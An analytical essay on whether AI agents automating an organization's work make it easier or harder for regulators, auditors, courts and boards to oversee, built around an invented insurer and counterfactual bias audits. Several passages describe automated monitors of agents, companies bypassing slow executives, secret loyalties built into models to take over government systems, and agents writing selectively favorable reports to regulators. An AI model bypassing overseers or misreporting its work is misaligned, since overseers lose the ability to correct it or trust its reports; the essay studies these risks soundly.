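# Does automating an organization's internal work make it easier or harder for outsiders to oversee?

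## What it means for outsiders to be able to read an organization

Companies and public bodies answer to people who do not run them. A regulator judges whether an insurer treats its customers fairly, an external auditor whether its accounts are sound, a court whether it owes a claimant money, and a board of directors whether its managers are doing their jobs. Legislatures oversee government agencies in a similar way. These overseers rarely see the work being done. They usually learn about it afterwards, and until recently they relied on documents written by employees and on the employees themselves. AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks on their own, now do some of the work. People disagree about whether overseers then find out more or less, partly because "finding out" can mean several things.

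An organization that outsiders can read is usually called legible. James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) applied the idea of legibility to governments and the societies they rule. Villagers may know who can graze which field in which month, but a tax official from the capital cannot learn this without more or less moving in. States therefore introduced standard measures, an official language, and a cadastral map showing each plot and its owner, so that an official could read the village from a desk. Scott titled his section on that map "The Cadastral Map as Objective Information for Outsiders". The map also left a good deal out, and the village then comes under pressure to resemble the simplified version that the official reads.

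Scott uses legibility to describe how well the state can read society. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to him in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), observed that a state must be able to read society to curb bandits or local bosses, but that one that reads it well cannot protect people from its own excesses. He added that neither kind of state has been very good at restraining its own officials.

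In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo uses "scrutability" to mean how well the world can comprehend its regulators, which he describes as something like the inverse of Scott's legibility. He divides it into two kinds. Decisional scrutability is whether outsiders can understand the reasons, evidence, assumptions and tradeoffs behind a decision. Responsibility scrutability is whether they can identify the official or institution that answers for it. Caputo thinks AI could improve both. He treats scrutability as a precondition for accountability and not as accountability itself; a court, for example, may fully understand an agency and still do nothing.

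For the purposes of oversight, legibility is how far an outsider can find out what an organization did, why, and who answers for it, in time to act. This definition takes the word from Scott and the direction from Caputo, and extends the idea to private firms. It breaks down into four questions.

1. **Does a record exist?** If nobody wrote the reason down and nobody remembers it, no legal power will produce it.
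2. **Can the overseer obtain it?** A record may sit on a server that the overseer has no right to search, or does not know about.
3. **Can the overseer understand it?** This includes having the hours to read it.
4. **Can the overseer act on it, in time and against someone?** A finding that arrives after the money has gone, or that attaches to nobody, changes little.

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the next. Caputo gives the example of a recent revision of the American air-quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number took three years and drew 700,000 public comments, and the preamble explaining the change ran to 200 pages. Anyone may read the record, but hardly anyone could check it. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted to the same difficulty during the deliberations over *Chevron*, a case that turned on technical questions about emissions: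 "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo thinks courts have increasingly settled for checking that an agency followed the right procedure because they were unable to check the substance.

Gayan Benedict's *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* (2025) lists three assumptions on which most regulation depends: that a responsible decision-maker can be found, that the law can compel that decision-maker, and that enforcement happens inside a known jurisdiction. All three look doubtful for the organizations Benedict has in mind, which AI runs almost entirely and whose owners may be anonymous. An ordinary licensed company that automates a department is easier to act against, because it still has an address, a licence that can be revoked and money to pay a fine. But it becomes harder to tell which person inside the company made a decision.

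### Sixty claims handlers

An invented example helps to separate the four questions. A home insurer has 60 claims handlers and receives 200,000 claims a year, so each handler decides about 3,300 a year, or about fifteen every working day.

Suppose a claims handler at an insurer refuses a claim for a ceiling ruined by water. The claim file holds the form, some photographs, a plumber's invoice, two lines of notes and the refusal letter. Other relevant records are kept elsewhere, including the handbook, a spreadsheet of monthly refusals, and an email in which a team leader asks everyone to look harder at leaks in older houses. The team leader also said some of what mattered in person, and nobody wrote it down.

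At fifteen claims a day, the handler will not remember the ceiling claim, but she will remember that pressure to refuse such claims began in the spring and who the team leader said was behind it. An investigator can question her, compare her account with a colleague's and follow up where they differ. But she may forget, lie or have moved to another country, and her two lines of notes may be a justification she typed after making up her mind. Human-run organizations often leave few written records, but for most decisions there is a person to ask.

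### What agents leave behind

Now the insurer replaces the 60 handlers with AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as databases, email or code. To handle the ceiling claim, an agent opens the policy, examines the photographs, looks up local repair prices, asks the claimant for another picture, and then pays or refuses the claim. Several agents may share the claim, with one checking the cover and another looking for signs of fraud.

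Such a system can produce three kinds of record, and people often confuse them. A *log* is a record of events that the system writes automatically, with times and identities. It might show that a particular agent opened a policy at 09:14 and sent a letter at 09:16. A log's value to an overseer depends partly on *agent identifiers*, persistent labels that tie each action to one agent and to the person or firm responsible for it. It also depends on nobody having edited the entries since, so some engineers build *tamper-evident* logs, in which an overseer can detect any later change.

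A *transcript* is the full record of one agent's run: the instructions it received, each action it took, the result of each action, and any reasoning it wrote. The log entry for the ceiling claim might fill a few lines, while the transcript might fill many pages. If the insurer keeps every transcript, it will store at least 200,000 new ones a year.

The *chain of thought* in a transcript is the reasoning that the underlying model writes before it acts. In the ceiling case, it might mention old staining in the photographs and an exclusion for gradual damage. This text may or may not reflect what drove the refusal, even though it reads like an explanation. The handler's notes had the same weakness, but the investigator could question the handler. With an agent, the investigator can instead use a *counterfactual test*, which involves running the system again with one input changed, such as the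 claimant's postcode, to see whether the decision changes. This test could not have been done cleanly with a person who had already seen the file.

### What each overseer can demand

Powers to demand records differ from country to country, but British and American rules show the general pattern.

Regulators have the broadest access. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how insurers treat customers, can require a firm to hand over information and documents, and can commission a report from an outside expert at the firm's expense. In the United States, state insurance departments send examiners to read samples of claim files. Regulators can do this without waiting for a lawsuit, but they have many firms to watch, so they must decide where to look.

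An external auditor has deep access to a company's records, but only to form an opinion on its accounts. Under Britain's Companies Act, an auditor may see the company's books at any time and may require its officers and employees to explain them. At the invented insurer, the auditor would check whether the company had set aside enough money for unpaid claims, and the fairness of one refusal over a ceiling would hardly come up.

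Once someone brings a case in an American federal court, each side can demand documents from the other, including electronic ones, and question witnesses under oath, as long as the demands are relevant and proportionate to what is at stake. A company can be required to provide a witness to testify to information the company has or can reasonably obtain. The claimant with the ruined ceiling might get the whole transcript of her own claim this way, but it would be much harder for her to get the other 199,999, which she would need to find any pattern. Legislative committees can also summon witnesses and documents, and tend to do so after a scandal.

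Directors have strong legal rights to information, but in practice most read what managers prepare for them. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, a director may inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and the courts expect the board to make a good-faith effort to have a working system of internal reporting.

Nearly all these powers apply to either documents or people who can answer questions. An auditor's right to an explanation from "officers and employees" does not cover an AI agent, which is neither. The auditor can question the manager who set up the agent, but that manager may know its instructions well and still not know why this ceiling failed.

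The insurer's head of claims may find the new process easier to read than the old one. She has a live display of refusals by region, can open any transcript, knows what the internal codes mean, and can call the engineer who wrote the instructions. If a number looks odd, she can change an instruction and see the effect by the afternoon. The regulator gets an extract months later, in a format the company chose. The auditor gets a sample relevant to the reserves, the court sees one claim, and the board gets a page each quarter. Outsiders who demand more also have to describe what they want, and someone who has never heard of the fraud-checking agent will not think to ask for its transcripts.

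Some of the answers may be with the company that built the agent, not the insurer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 leading agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers, and finds that most of the developers share little about safety, evaluations or effects on society. An overseer with full access to the insurer could still lack information about how its agents behave in tests.

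### How far the work is automated already

Few organizations have gone as far as the invented insurer. The broadest recent figures come from the consultancy McKinsey. Its report *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between May and June. Among respondents at organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said their organization was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 percent. The shares are much lower within any single function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026) notes that, of all respondents, 12 percent reported scaling agents in IT, 11 percent in knowledge management and 3 percent in manufacturing.

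These are people's own descriptions of their employers, gathered by a firm that advises on AI, and "scaling" can mean many things. The industry breakdown for agents includes only 44 respondents from insurance, too few to say much about insurers. The survey also gives some reason to think that most of the human witnesses still work there. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 14 percent of respondents at organizations using AI reported an AI-related fall in total headcount over the past year, while two-thirds reported little or no change.

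American federal agencies also reported 3,611 uses of AI in the inventory that Caputo cites, and classed 445 of them as high-impact. The count covers every kind of AI, so it doesn't measure how many AI agents are in use.

The most detailed figures for a single organization come from the AI developer Anthropic, which published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. The paper includes an index of how much of Anthropic's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anjaly Raj, in *AI is now building AI* (2026), reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August,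 up from less than 1 percent in February, and that more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 ("collaborates") or above. None of it was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic measured itself using internal records, including workplace messages on Slack, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The rise since February is so large that a rough method is unlikely to explain all of it, but the 26% figure itself is less trustworthy.

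The same publication gives a real example of the gap between what managers and outsiders can see. An automated monitor checks every action by those agents before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Anthropic's staff can look into any of the blocked decisions, while the public has only the published figures.

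Anthropic also said it would bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own employees, as Shirin Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of what outsiders can then pass on. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had a high level of access, but Anthropic kept the right to redact anything non-public from the published text. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions because, it said, the evidence could help other developers move faster.

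## The case that automation makes organizations easier to oversee

People who think automation helps overseers are comparing the automated firm with the human-run office, where files are thin and witnesses may lie or may never have understood their own reasons. They can accept that insiders still see far more than outsiders do. Tshilidzi Marwala makes the hopeful half of the argument in the United Nations University's *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe* (2026). He says that much opportunism depends on knowing something that others don't, and that AI, combined with the spread of digital data, "makes hiding harder". He expects checks that used to come with the annual audit to become nearly continuous.

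The argument is that software records its own steps, auditors can rerun it, AI can read the records, and colleagues have fewer chances to settle things privately.

### Records that nobody has to write

The oldest part of this case dates from the 1980s, when Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School spent years studying mills, banks and offices that were moving to computers. She noticed that computers, unlike earlier machines, also produced data about the work they did. Her *Short-Circuiting New Technology* (1988) gives the example of an assembly-line robot that replaces a worker at welding or spray painting and also produces data about its own activity, which appear on a screen or printout. Back-office systems that sped up clerical work likewise collected data about the business and its clients. She called this effect "informating", as a counterpart to automating. Her website describes the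 result as a growing "electronic text" that makes visible activities that had been partly or completely opaque.

At the invented insurer, the claims handler's two lines of notes took her some effort, and she wrote them for her team leader. An agent's log takes almost no extra effort, because it comes from the same operations as the decision. To open a policy, the agent has to send a request to a database, which can record it. The entries also have the same format for all 200,000 claims. An investigator who suspects that in the spring the insurer began refusing claims for leaks in older houses can count the refusals by week and by building age. With human handlers, she would have had to piece this together from a spreadsheet and a round of interviews.

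The records that automation produces as a by-product cover only what the system handled. Zuboff's robot could record every weld and still leave no record of why the company wanted the part. The argument also depends on engineers turning on all of the logging when they set it up and leaving it on.

### Asking the same question twice

Lawyers can run an algorithm again, which they could never do with a human decision-maker, however good that person's notes were. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) base the best-known argument that automation helps oversight on this difference. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, they claim that discrimination is easier to prove when an algorithm takes part in the decision, or at least "should be, and can be made to be".

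In general, nobody can work out what an algorithm will do by reading its code; they have to run it. But someone trying to explain why a firm hires fewer women doesn't need to read the code. She can examine the data that went into the algorithm, then change the inputs and see how the output changes. She can't do either with a human manager.

With access to a hiring algorithm, Kleinberg and colleagues call it "trivial" to test whether a given candidate would have succeeded if one characteristic had been different. If a manager is asked whether he would have hired a rejected woman had she been a man, his answer is worth very little, because he may lie or may not know. Kleinberg and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which hiring managers spent about six seconds on each résumé. Researchers can measure bias across many employers by sending them similar résumés under different names, and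 have found that typically African-American names drew fewer replies. But this method cannot establish what happened to one past applicant.

Their second argument concerns how people build these systems. They distinguish the *screener*, which scores each applicant, from the *trainer*, which produces the screener from past data. For the trainer, people choose which outcome to predict, which information to make available, and how to run the training, including which past cases to use. A police force that trains its system to predict arrests will hire different officers from one that trains it to predict good relations with the neighborhood. The screener follows more or less mechanically from these choices, so an investigator can look for bias in each one. If she suspects that someone tampered with the training, she can repeat it with the same data and see whether her version predicts much better.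 She can also calculate how much performance the firm would lose for each reduction in the gap between groups, and a court could use those numbers to check a claim of business necessity.

Less of this second argument applies to AI agents. Kleinberg and colleagues considered algorithms that predict one outcome from a fixed table of data. The insurer's agents run on a general language model. Another company trained that model on material the insurer has never seen, and did not train it to predict a single outcome such as "fraud". The nearest equivalents to the trainer's choices are the instructions the insurer wrote and the list of documents the agents may open. An auditor can still rerun the agents' decisions.

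### Ten thousand claims with the names changed

Suppose the regulator hears that the insurer treats customers with Pakistani surnames unfairly. Last year the insurer received 10,000 claims from such customers and refused 2,300 of them. The regulator appoints an auditor, who replaces each surname with a common English one, changes nothing else in the file, and runs all 10,000 claims again. The decision changes for 400 claims, or 4 percent.

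That figure means little without a comparison. Language models can give different answers to identical inputs, so the auditor also reruns the files with nothing changed, and 160 decisions flip anyway. The invented results look like this:

| | Refusal becomes payment | Payment becomes refusal | Total flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 80 | 80 | 160 (1.6%) |
| Surname changed | 330 | 70 | 400 (4%) |

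The direction of the flips matters more than the total. If surnames made no difference, the original run and the rerun would be two draws from the same process, and flips would be equally likely in either direction. The auditor would then expect about 200 of the 400 flips to go each way, with a standard deviation of 10 (the square root of 400 × ½ × ½). She found that 330 went from refusal to payment, which is 13 standard deviations above the expected number and too many to plausibly attribute to chance. The English surnames turned a net 260 refusals into payments, which lowered the refusal rate from 23 percent to 20.4 percent.

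She had to rerun the paid claims as well as the refused ones. If she had rerun only the 2,300 refusals and changed nothing, 80 would still have become payments, and there would have been no paid claims in the sample that could become refusals. The system would then have looked unfair even if it was only erratic.

The auditor can conclude that, with this model and these instructions, the surname alone caused refusals. Her test is much stronger evidence than a difference in refusal rates, which might come from older houses or cheaper policies, and she got it without anyone at the insurer admitting it. But she can't yet identify the 260 customers, because some of the 330 flips are noise. She might settle one customer's case by running it 50 times under each surname and comparing the results. She also doesn't know whether anyone at the insurer intended this.

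Even if the surname test had found nothing, it would not have cleared the insurer. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that an algorithm with no access to race may use something correlated with it. The agent might ignore surnames but be harsher with certain postcodes. The auditor can change the postcode too, but it also affects repair prices and flood risk, which an insurer has good reason to consider. She has to judge which of these to hold constant, and more computing can't settle that. American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, in which someone fares worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking practice burdens one group more. The surname test bears on disparate treatment, while the postcode test bears mostly on disparate impact, which the firm may try to justify.

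The test also only compares the system with itself. If the agents wrongly refuse every claim for a slow leak, changing the customer's surname will reverse hardly any of those decisions.

### The exact version

One objection is that the auditor needs the same system that made the original decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues limit their framework to cases in which the trainer, the screener and the data are "fixed, stored objects". They note that systems in web search and online advertising change so quickly that a firm may have no snapshot of the earlier version.

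The insurer's agents are in between. Staff may revise the instructions every week, and the model's developer may withdraw a version before the auditor arrives. If she reruns March's claims on October's model, she learns how October's model behaves, which is useful to future customers but weak evidence about why the insurer refused a claim in March.

Missing versions are a bigger problem than the lack of repeatable answers from language models, which critics sometimes also raise. The auditor measured the variation in answers and allowed for it, and she can reduce its effect by paying for more runs, but more runs won't recover a version that nobody kept.

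This test is also harder to run on agents that work in many steps. The original agent asked the claimant for another photograph, and the auditor can supply the stored one. But under the new surname, the agent might ask for a plumber's report it didn't request the first time, and the file contains no answer. The auditor can stop there and record the extra request as a difference in treatment, or she can make up a reply, but then the result depends partly on what she made up.

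Kleinberg and colleagues would solve the storage problem by legally requiring firms to keep every component, including the training data, and to make it available for examination and experiment. They admit that the cost could be large, but point out that after the 2008 financial crisis the Dodd-Frank Act required firms to keep records of every transaction in a $400 trillion swaps market. Without such rules, they think, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. The optimists' most-cited case therefore depends on legal requirements. The researchers already had the data for their paper, which came from a national survey of students and from New York bail cases, but an overseer often starts without anything comparable.

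### The cost of reading

Somebody has to suspect a problem before rerunning decisions. Finding a suspicious pattern usually means reading, and automation produces far more to read. At 20 pages each, the insurer's transcripts would total four million pages a year. One person reading 300 pages a day for 220 days would get through 66,000, so reading everything would take about 60 people, as many as the claims handlers the agents replaced.

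Caputo thinks AI could change this, and his argument begins with the railroads. In 1871 a train ran into another at Revere, near Boston, and killed 29 people. An investigation found that the railroad had broken no law. Legislatures and courts could not keep up with the industry, so in 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission and staffed it with experts. The experts understood freight rates, but judges could not evaluate their economics, so they only checked that the commission had heard enough evidence and followed a fair procedure. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap". A government needs expertise to deal with new technology, but that expertise makes it harder for courts, legislators and voters to follow what the government is doing. He finds the same trap in the New Deal of the 1930s and again with computers and complex science after World War II.

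Earlier office technology sometimes produced better records, but it did not end the trap. Punch cards helped the Social Security Administration register 26 million workers in four months. Overseers still needed human experts to make sense of what a complex agency did, and they never had enough of them. Caputo hopes AI can work on the complexity itself. A legislator's assistant could ask which assumptions lie behind an agency's cost estimate, and how the conclusion would change with a different discount rate. Outsiders could query large records "at much lower marginal cost", and the cost of oversight might then grow more slowly than the complexity of the organization being overseen.

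He expects this to work best where officials apply fairly definite rules to large numbers of individual cases, as they do for disability benefits. Insurance claims are similar. A model could read all four million pages and flag for the auditor the few hundred claims in which, say, the stated reason for refusal does not match the photographs. She would still have to check those herself, and she'd want to test a sample of the claims the model didn't flag.

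Caputo also argues that automation lets one correction affect more cases. If one of thousands of human adjudicators is biased, a successful appeal fixes one decision and may not change how that person decides the next case. An order to fix an algorithm affects every case the algorithm handles. But a mistake in the algorithm also affects every case, and the insurer repeats it across the country until somebody finds it.

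Caputo's own caveats are substantial. He writes that the reasons for a frontier model's decision exist, if anywhere, in patterns of activation inside the model that people cannot yet interpret. He also says that AI would move complexity rather than remove it. A court still could not judge a model of how pollution spreads through the air, but it could check that the agency had validated and monitored the model, while technical auditors checked whether the model worked. Caputo proposes legal ways to make such audits count. Even so, the judge would be in much the same position as Justice Stevens, deferring to the auditors instead of the agency. That is an improvement if the auditors are independent of the agency and good at their jobs.

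### What used to go unsaid

In the human-run claims department, the team leader gave some important instructions in person. An agent isn't there to hear them, so if managers want it to check claims for leaks in older houses more closely, somebody has to write that into its instructions. If the insurer keeps old versions of those instructions, there will be a record of who made the change and when.

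Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about hiring. A manager can say he is looking for "good workers" without defining the term, but whoever builds an algorithm has to specify what it should predict. This makes pretexts harder to maintain. A firm might choose punctuality as the outcome because it expects the choice to exclude women, then tell the court that it values punctuality most. If years of its performance reviews and promotions hardly mention punctuality, that explanation is not credible. They add that, with proper regulation, an investigator can see every time a person overrode the algorithm. At the insurer, she could list every refusal that a manager reversed and ask who those customers were.

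People who hold unrecorded knowledge sometimes understand what they would lose if it were recorded. Zuboff described bank loan officers who refused to take part in an important technology project. The project would have exposed credit records that they felt they "owned" and changed how the bank made lending decisions.

This part of the case has two weaknesses. Managers may still agree in conversation to save money before the end of the year, and then write an instruction that only tells the agent to apply the exclusion for gradual damage strictly, which leaves their motive out of the record. Kleinberg and colleagues also say that an algorithm has no "hidden agenda". That is a fair description of a system that predicts one stated outcome, but it is much less clearly true of a general language model, whose training may have given it tendencies that nobody at the insurer wrote down or knows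 about.

### Who learns first

Even if all four parts of the case are right about what can be found out, they leave open who can find it out. In the 1980s, Zuboff complained that managers fought to remain the "exclusive guardians" of an organization's key knowledge, and she described a pharmaceutical company whose top management shut down a computer conferencing system because it bypassed the chain of command. *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a review of her book in The Christian Science Monitor, summarized her evidence as showing that most managers restrict computers' ability to make information available to all, and are likely to embrace their use for watching workers. Managers who are slow to share information with their own staff are unlikely to volunteer it to a regulator.

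Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, give an economic reason to expect knowledge to collect at the top of organizations. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because much of the knowledge it needs is local and hard to put into words, such as what a shopkeeper knows about her customers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can increasingly turn such knowledge into data that a company can store and copy, and that it also enables headquarters to process the data. Their example is Walmart, where machine learning on detailed sales data can now give a distant executive the advantage over the person in the shop.

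Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a firm with two local managers and a headquarters to ask who should own its assets. As long as a manager's knowledge stays with her, the firm does better if she controls the local assets, because she then has more reason to keep learning about them. Once the company can extract her knowledge, the gains from coordination outweigh this benefit. Let λ be the factor by which central direction multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort, and α the share of the ordinary return she could get on her own. Central ownership is then sure to be better whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If she could get a fifth of the ordinary return alone, the threshold is 1.6. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they consider the early evidence largely consistent with this. They also warn that concentrated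 economic power can lead to concentrated political power.

The model contains no regulator, auditor or court, so we can only infer what it implies for them. Keeping the knowledge in a single store would help an investigator, who could obtain it with one demand instead of tracking down 60 people. But those 60 people were also sources that headquarters did not control. A handler could tell the regulator about the pressure that began in the spring even if the head of claims didn't want the regulator to know. After the change, the store may hold a far better account of that spring than any handler could have given, but the head of claims decides who sees it unless the law requires otherwise.

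## The case that automation makes organizations harder to oversee

Pessimists can accept most of what optimists say about logs and reruns. They argue that overseers have also benefited from limits on human organizations that nobody designed for oversight. An office of sixty people can do only so much in a day and changes its habits slowly, and its managers need the cooperation of staff who might refuse or talk to someone outside.

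*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a general version of this argument. It argues that economies and states stay roughly in line with what people want partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labor and thought. The paper suggests that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The paper is about whole societies, but a regulator overseeing one insurer depends on the insurer's staff in a similar way.

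### More than five examiners can read

Suppose the regulator sends five examiners to the invented insurer for a year. At the same 300 pages a day each, they will read 330,000 pages. When people handled the claims, a file might have been five pages long, so the examiners could have read 66,000 files, a third of the year's total, and would have found little in most of them.

Say an agent's 20-page transcript covers 40 steps, where a step is one action, such as opening a document or sending a message. The agent may also hand parts of the job to four helper agents, and each helper may have four helpers of its own. If every run is the same length, the numbers grow quickly:

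| | Runs per claim | Steps per year | Claims the examiners can read | Share of all claims | Chance of including a rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 8 million | 16,500 | 8.25% | 82% |
| One agent, four helpers | 5 | 40 million | 3,300 | 1.65% | 28% |
| Each helper has four more | 21 | 168 million | 786 | 0.39% | 8% |

The last column gives the chance that examiners choosing claims at random would pick at least one that went wrong in some unusual way, if 20 of the 200,000 did.

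The falling share matters less than it seems for common faults. The precision of a random sample depends mainly on how many claims the examiners read, and 786 would be enough to measure a 5 percent error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. But the sample is more likely to miss rare faults, which may be the ones that nobody at the company has noticed either.

Some faults also arise between agents. An insurer's fraud-checking agent might write "possible older staining, check", and the agent that checks the cover might treat this as a finding of gradual damage. Each transcript would look reasonable on its own. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight can become overloaded before people can intervene. They use an internal claims pipeline as an example of the simplest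 case, in which one organization governs every agent. If the insurer's agents negotiate with a repair company's agents, a fault can arise between them that neither company's controls can reach.

Anthropic's automated monitor examined more than a billion decisions by the company's agents in a single month. But whether this volume leaves outsiders understanding less is still debated. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists several reasons why automation might not reduce their understanding. Agents leave logs, and a company can monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with employees. Automating routine work could also give staff more time for oversight.

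That extra time may help less than expected. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies decades of research on automation to AI agents and argues that overseeing agents makes people worse at oversight. Overseers report difficulty staying engaged, and research in several fields has found that long use of automated systems harms critical thinking. An examiner who has approved 700 sensible refusals in a row probably reads the next one less carefully than the first.

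### Fifty quarters between board meetings

Overseers act slowly. Boards meet every few months, examiners visit every few years, and a lawsuit may take longer than either. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and she doubts they will simply carry over to AI speeds. Her main concern is that a small elite could gain control of a country's important decisions, which would be a far more serious failure of oversight than a late insurance audit.

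In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute offers the analogy of a human CEO who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of the company she runs. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes how the company then finds well-meaning ways to bypass its slow and often absent executive so that it no longer has to wait for her. On the same scale, a board that met once a quarter would miss 50 quarters of the company's time, or twelve and a half years, between meetings.

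Aguirre writes about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the insurer's agents are nowhere near that capable. Using agents also doesn't make claims arrive any faster. About 50,000 will come in between two quarterly board meetings whether people or agents decide them.

The process itself can change much faster, though. Staff who revise the agents' instructions every week will make 13 revisions in a quarter, while an agent that adjusts them every hour in response to the latest results will make 2,184, each building on the one before. The board would then be reading about a process that no longer exists, and a regulator who arrived a year later would be even further behind.

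This affects the fourth question, whether an overseer can act in time. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes problems with both stopping agents and undoing their actions. A stop switch triggered by certain events requires somebody to specify those events in advance, which is difficult when agents work in new situations. Undoing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to. Even if the insurer pays a wrongly refused claim a year late, the claimant may already have sold the house.

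So far the speed problem is mostly an analogy and a forecast. Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a workshop that similarly concluded that faster progress from automated AI research would make it harder for executives, policymakers and the public to notice, understand and intervene. The analogy also leaves out that an insurer can make every agent wait until a check is complete, whereas Aguirre's CEO cannot freeze her company while she thinks. But people cannot do all of that checking at the agents' pace, so the insurer would have to let another AI system do most of it.

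### Reasons that nobody can read

Marwala argues that AI makes it harder to hide things, but he also gives a reason to think automation impedes oversight. In UNU's *When Everyone Can See Everything, Who Actually Understands Anything?* (2026), he observes that a data scientist, a board member and a regulator can draw very different insights from the same dashboard. Owners used to worry about what managers were hiding, and developed contracts and audits to find out. Marwala thinks the opacity now lies in the algorithm. Nobody chose it, and no single person can clear it up, because its sources are spread across data, code and training.

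The insurer's transcript contains the agent's written reasoning about the ceiling, but the refusal came from calculations inside a model that, as Caputo acknowledges, people cannot yet interpret. Outsiders may therefore have trouble with the first question as well as the third, since even a complete transcript could omit the reason for the refusal.

Nobody can look inside a claims handler's brain either, and the auditor's surname test worked without anyone examining the model's internals, so pessimists need to explain why opacity is worse in an agent. One possible explanation is that investigators, being people, know roughly how people go wrong. They can ask whether a tired handler rushed, or whether one with a bonus at stake was strict. They have less idea which of an agent's inputs to change, and a counterfactual test only shows the effects of the inputs someone thinks to change.

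Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that human overseers can monitor them, interpret their output correctly and stop them. But Gardhouse and colleagues consider it naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behavior in real time, or that halting and reversing its actions will be technically feasible.

Overseers could hire specialists, but they would struggle to match the salaries offered elsewhere. The EU's AI Office, which is responsible for general-purpose models, had 125 staff in late 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy analysts. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for its senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000. METR, which has about 30 staff and focuses almost entirely on the risks of AI agents, offers $200,000 to $340,000 for technical jobs, and the leading AI companies can pay more.

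### Fewer people who know

An insurer that mistreats customers by pressuring its 60 claims handlers to refuse claims needs all 60 to keep quiet. Suppose each handler has a 2 percent chance of telling the regulator about the pressure. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70 percent. If the insurer automates the work and keeps only four people to run the AI agents, the regulator loses 56 possible sources, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 percent. The 70 percent figure is probably too high, because real colleagues influence one another and many would assume that somebody else had already spoken. The four remaining employees may also know more than any handler did.

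This loss mainly affects the second question, whether overseers can obtain information, because investigators often learn where to look from an employee.

Employees can also refuse to go along with a harmful plan before outsiders have to deal with it. Hadshar points out that anyone who wants to run Amazon or launch a coup currently needs many people to cooperate. She expects AI to remove this limit. In one of her scenarios, the head of an AI company builds secret loyalties into its models so that he can later take control of government systems. Today, many employees might notice something strange before a major model is released. If AI did nearly all of the work, a few executives might be able to insert these loyalties unobserved. A few people are also easier to bribe or threaten than a whole department, and they have fewer colleagues to talk them out of a foolish plan.

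This can happen even if a company keeps all its employees, because it can gradually move the important work away from them, as a chess team might stop consulting a human player who only slowed down the computer. McKinsey's survey is somewhat reassuring about layoffs, but it doesn't measure how many of the remaining employees still know what their company is doing.

The number of informed people might not fall, at least for a while. If AI makes each employee much more productive, hiring another one may become more worthwhile, and companies might move people into oversight as agents take over routine work. Companies could also use some of the additional AI labor to audit decisions or report misconduct. But management would have to want this oversight and have AI it could trust to carry it out. An automated company may also be easier for a government to take over, because the government would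 need fewer employees' consent. A regulator that gained deep control of the company's systems might itself need oversight.

### Reports by the company's own agents

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes regulatory oversight as currently mainly retrospective and reliant on information and analysis from the regulated company. It also describes a real risk that oversight will become formal compliance and no longer give anyone substantive control.

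The insurer might eventually have agents write the board's quarterly page, the notices of serious errors and the replies to the regulator. If it tells them to be accurate and to present the company favorably, an agent could write that refusals fell in nine of twelve regions and leave out that they doubled in the other three. Human analysts and press officers have long done this too, but an analyst knows what she left out, as do the colleagues who read her draft, and an investigator can ask them about it.

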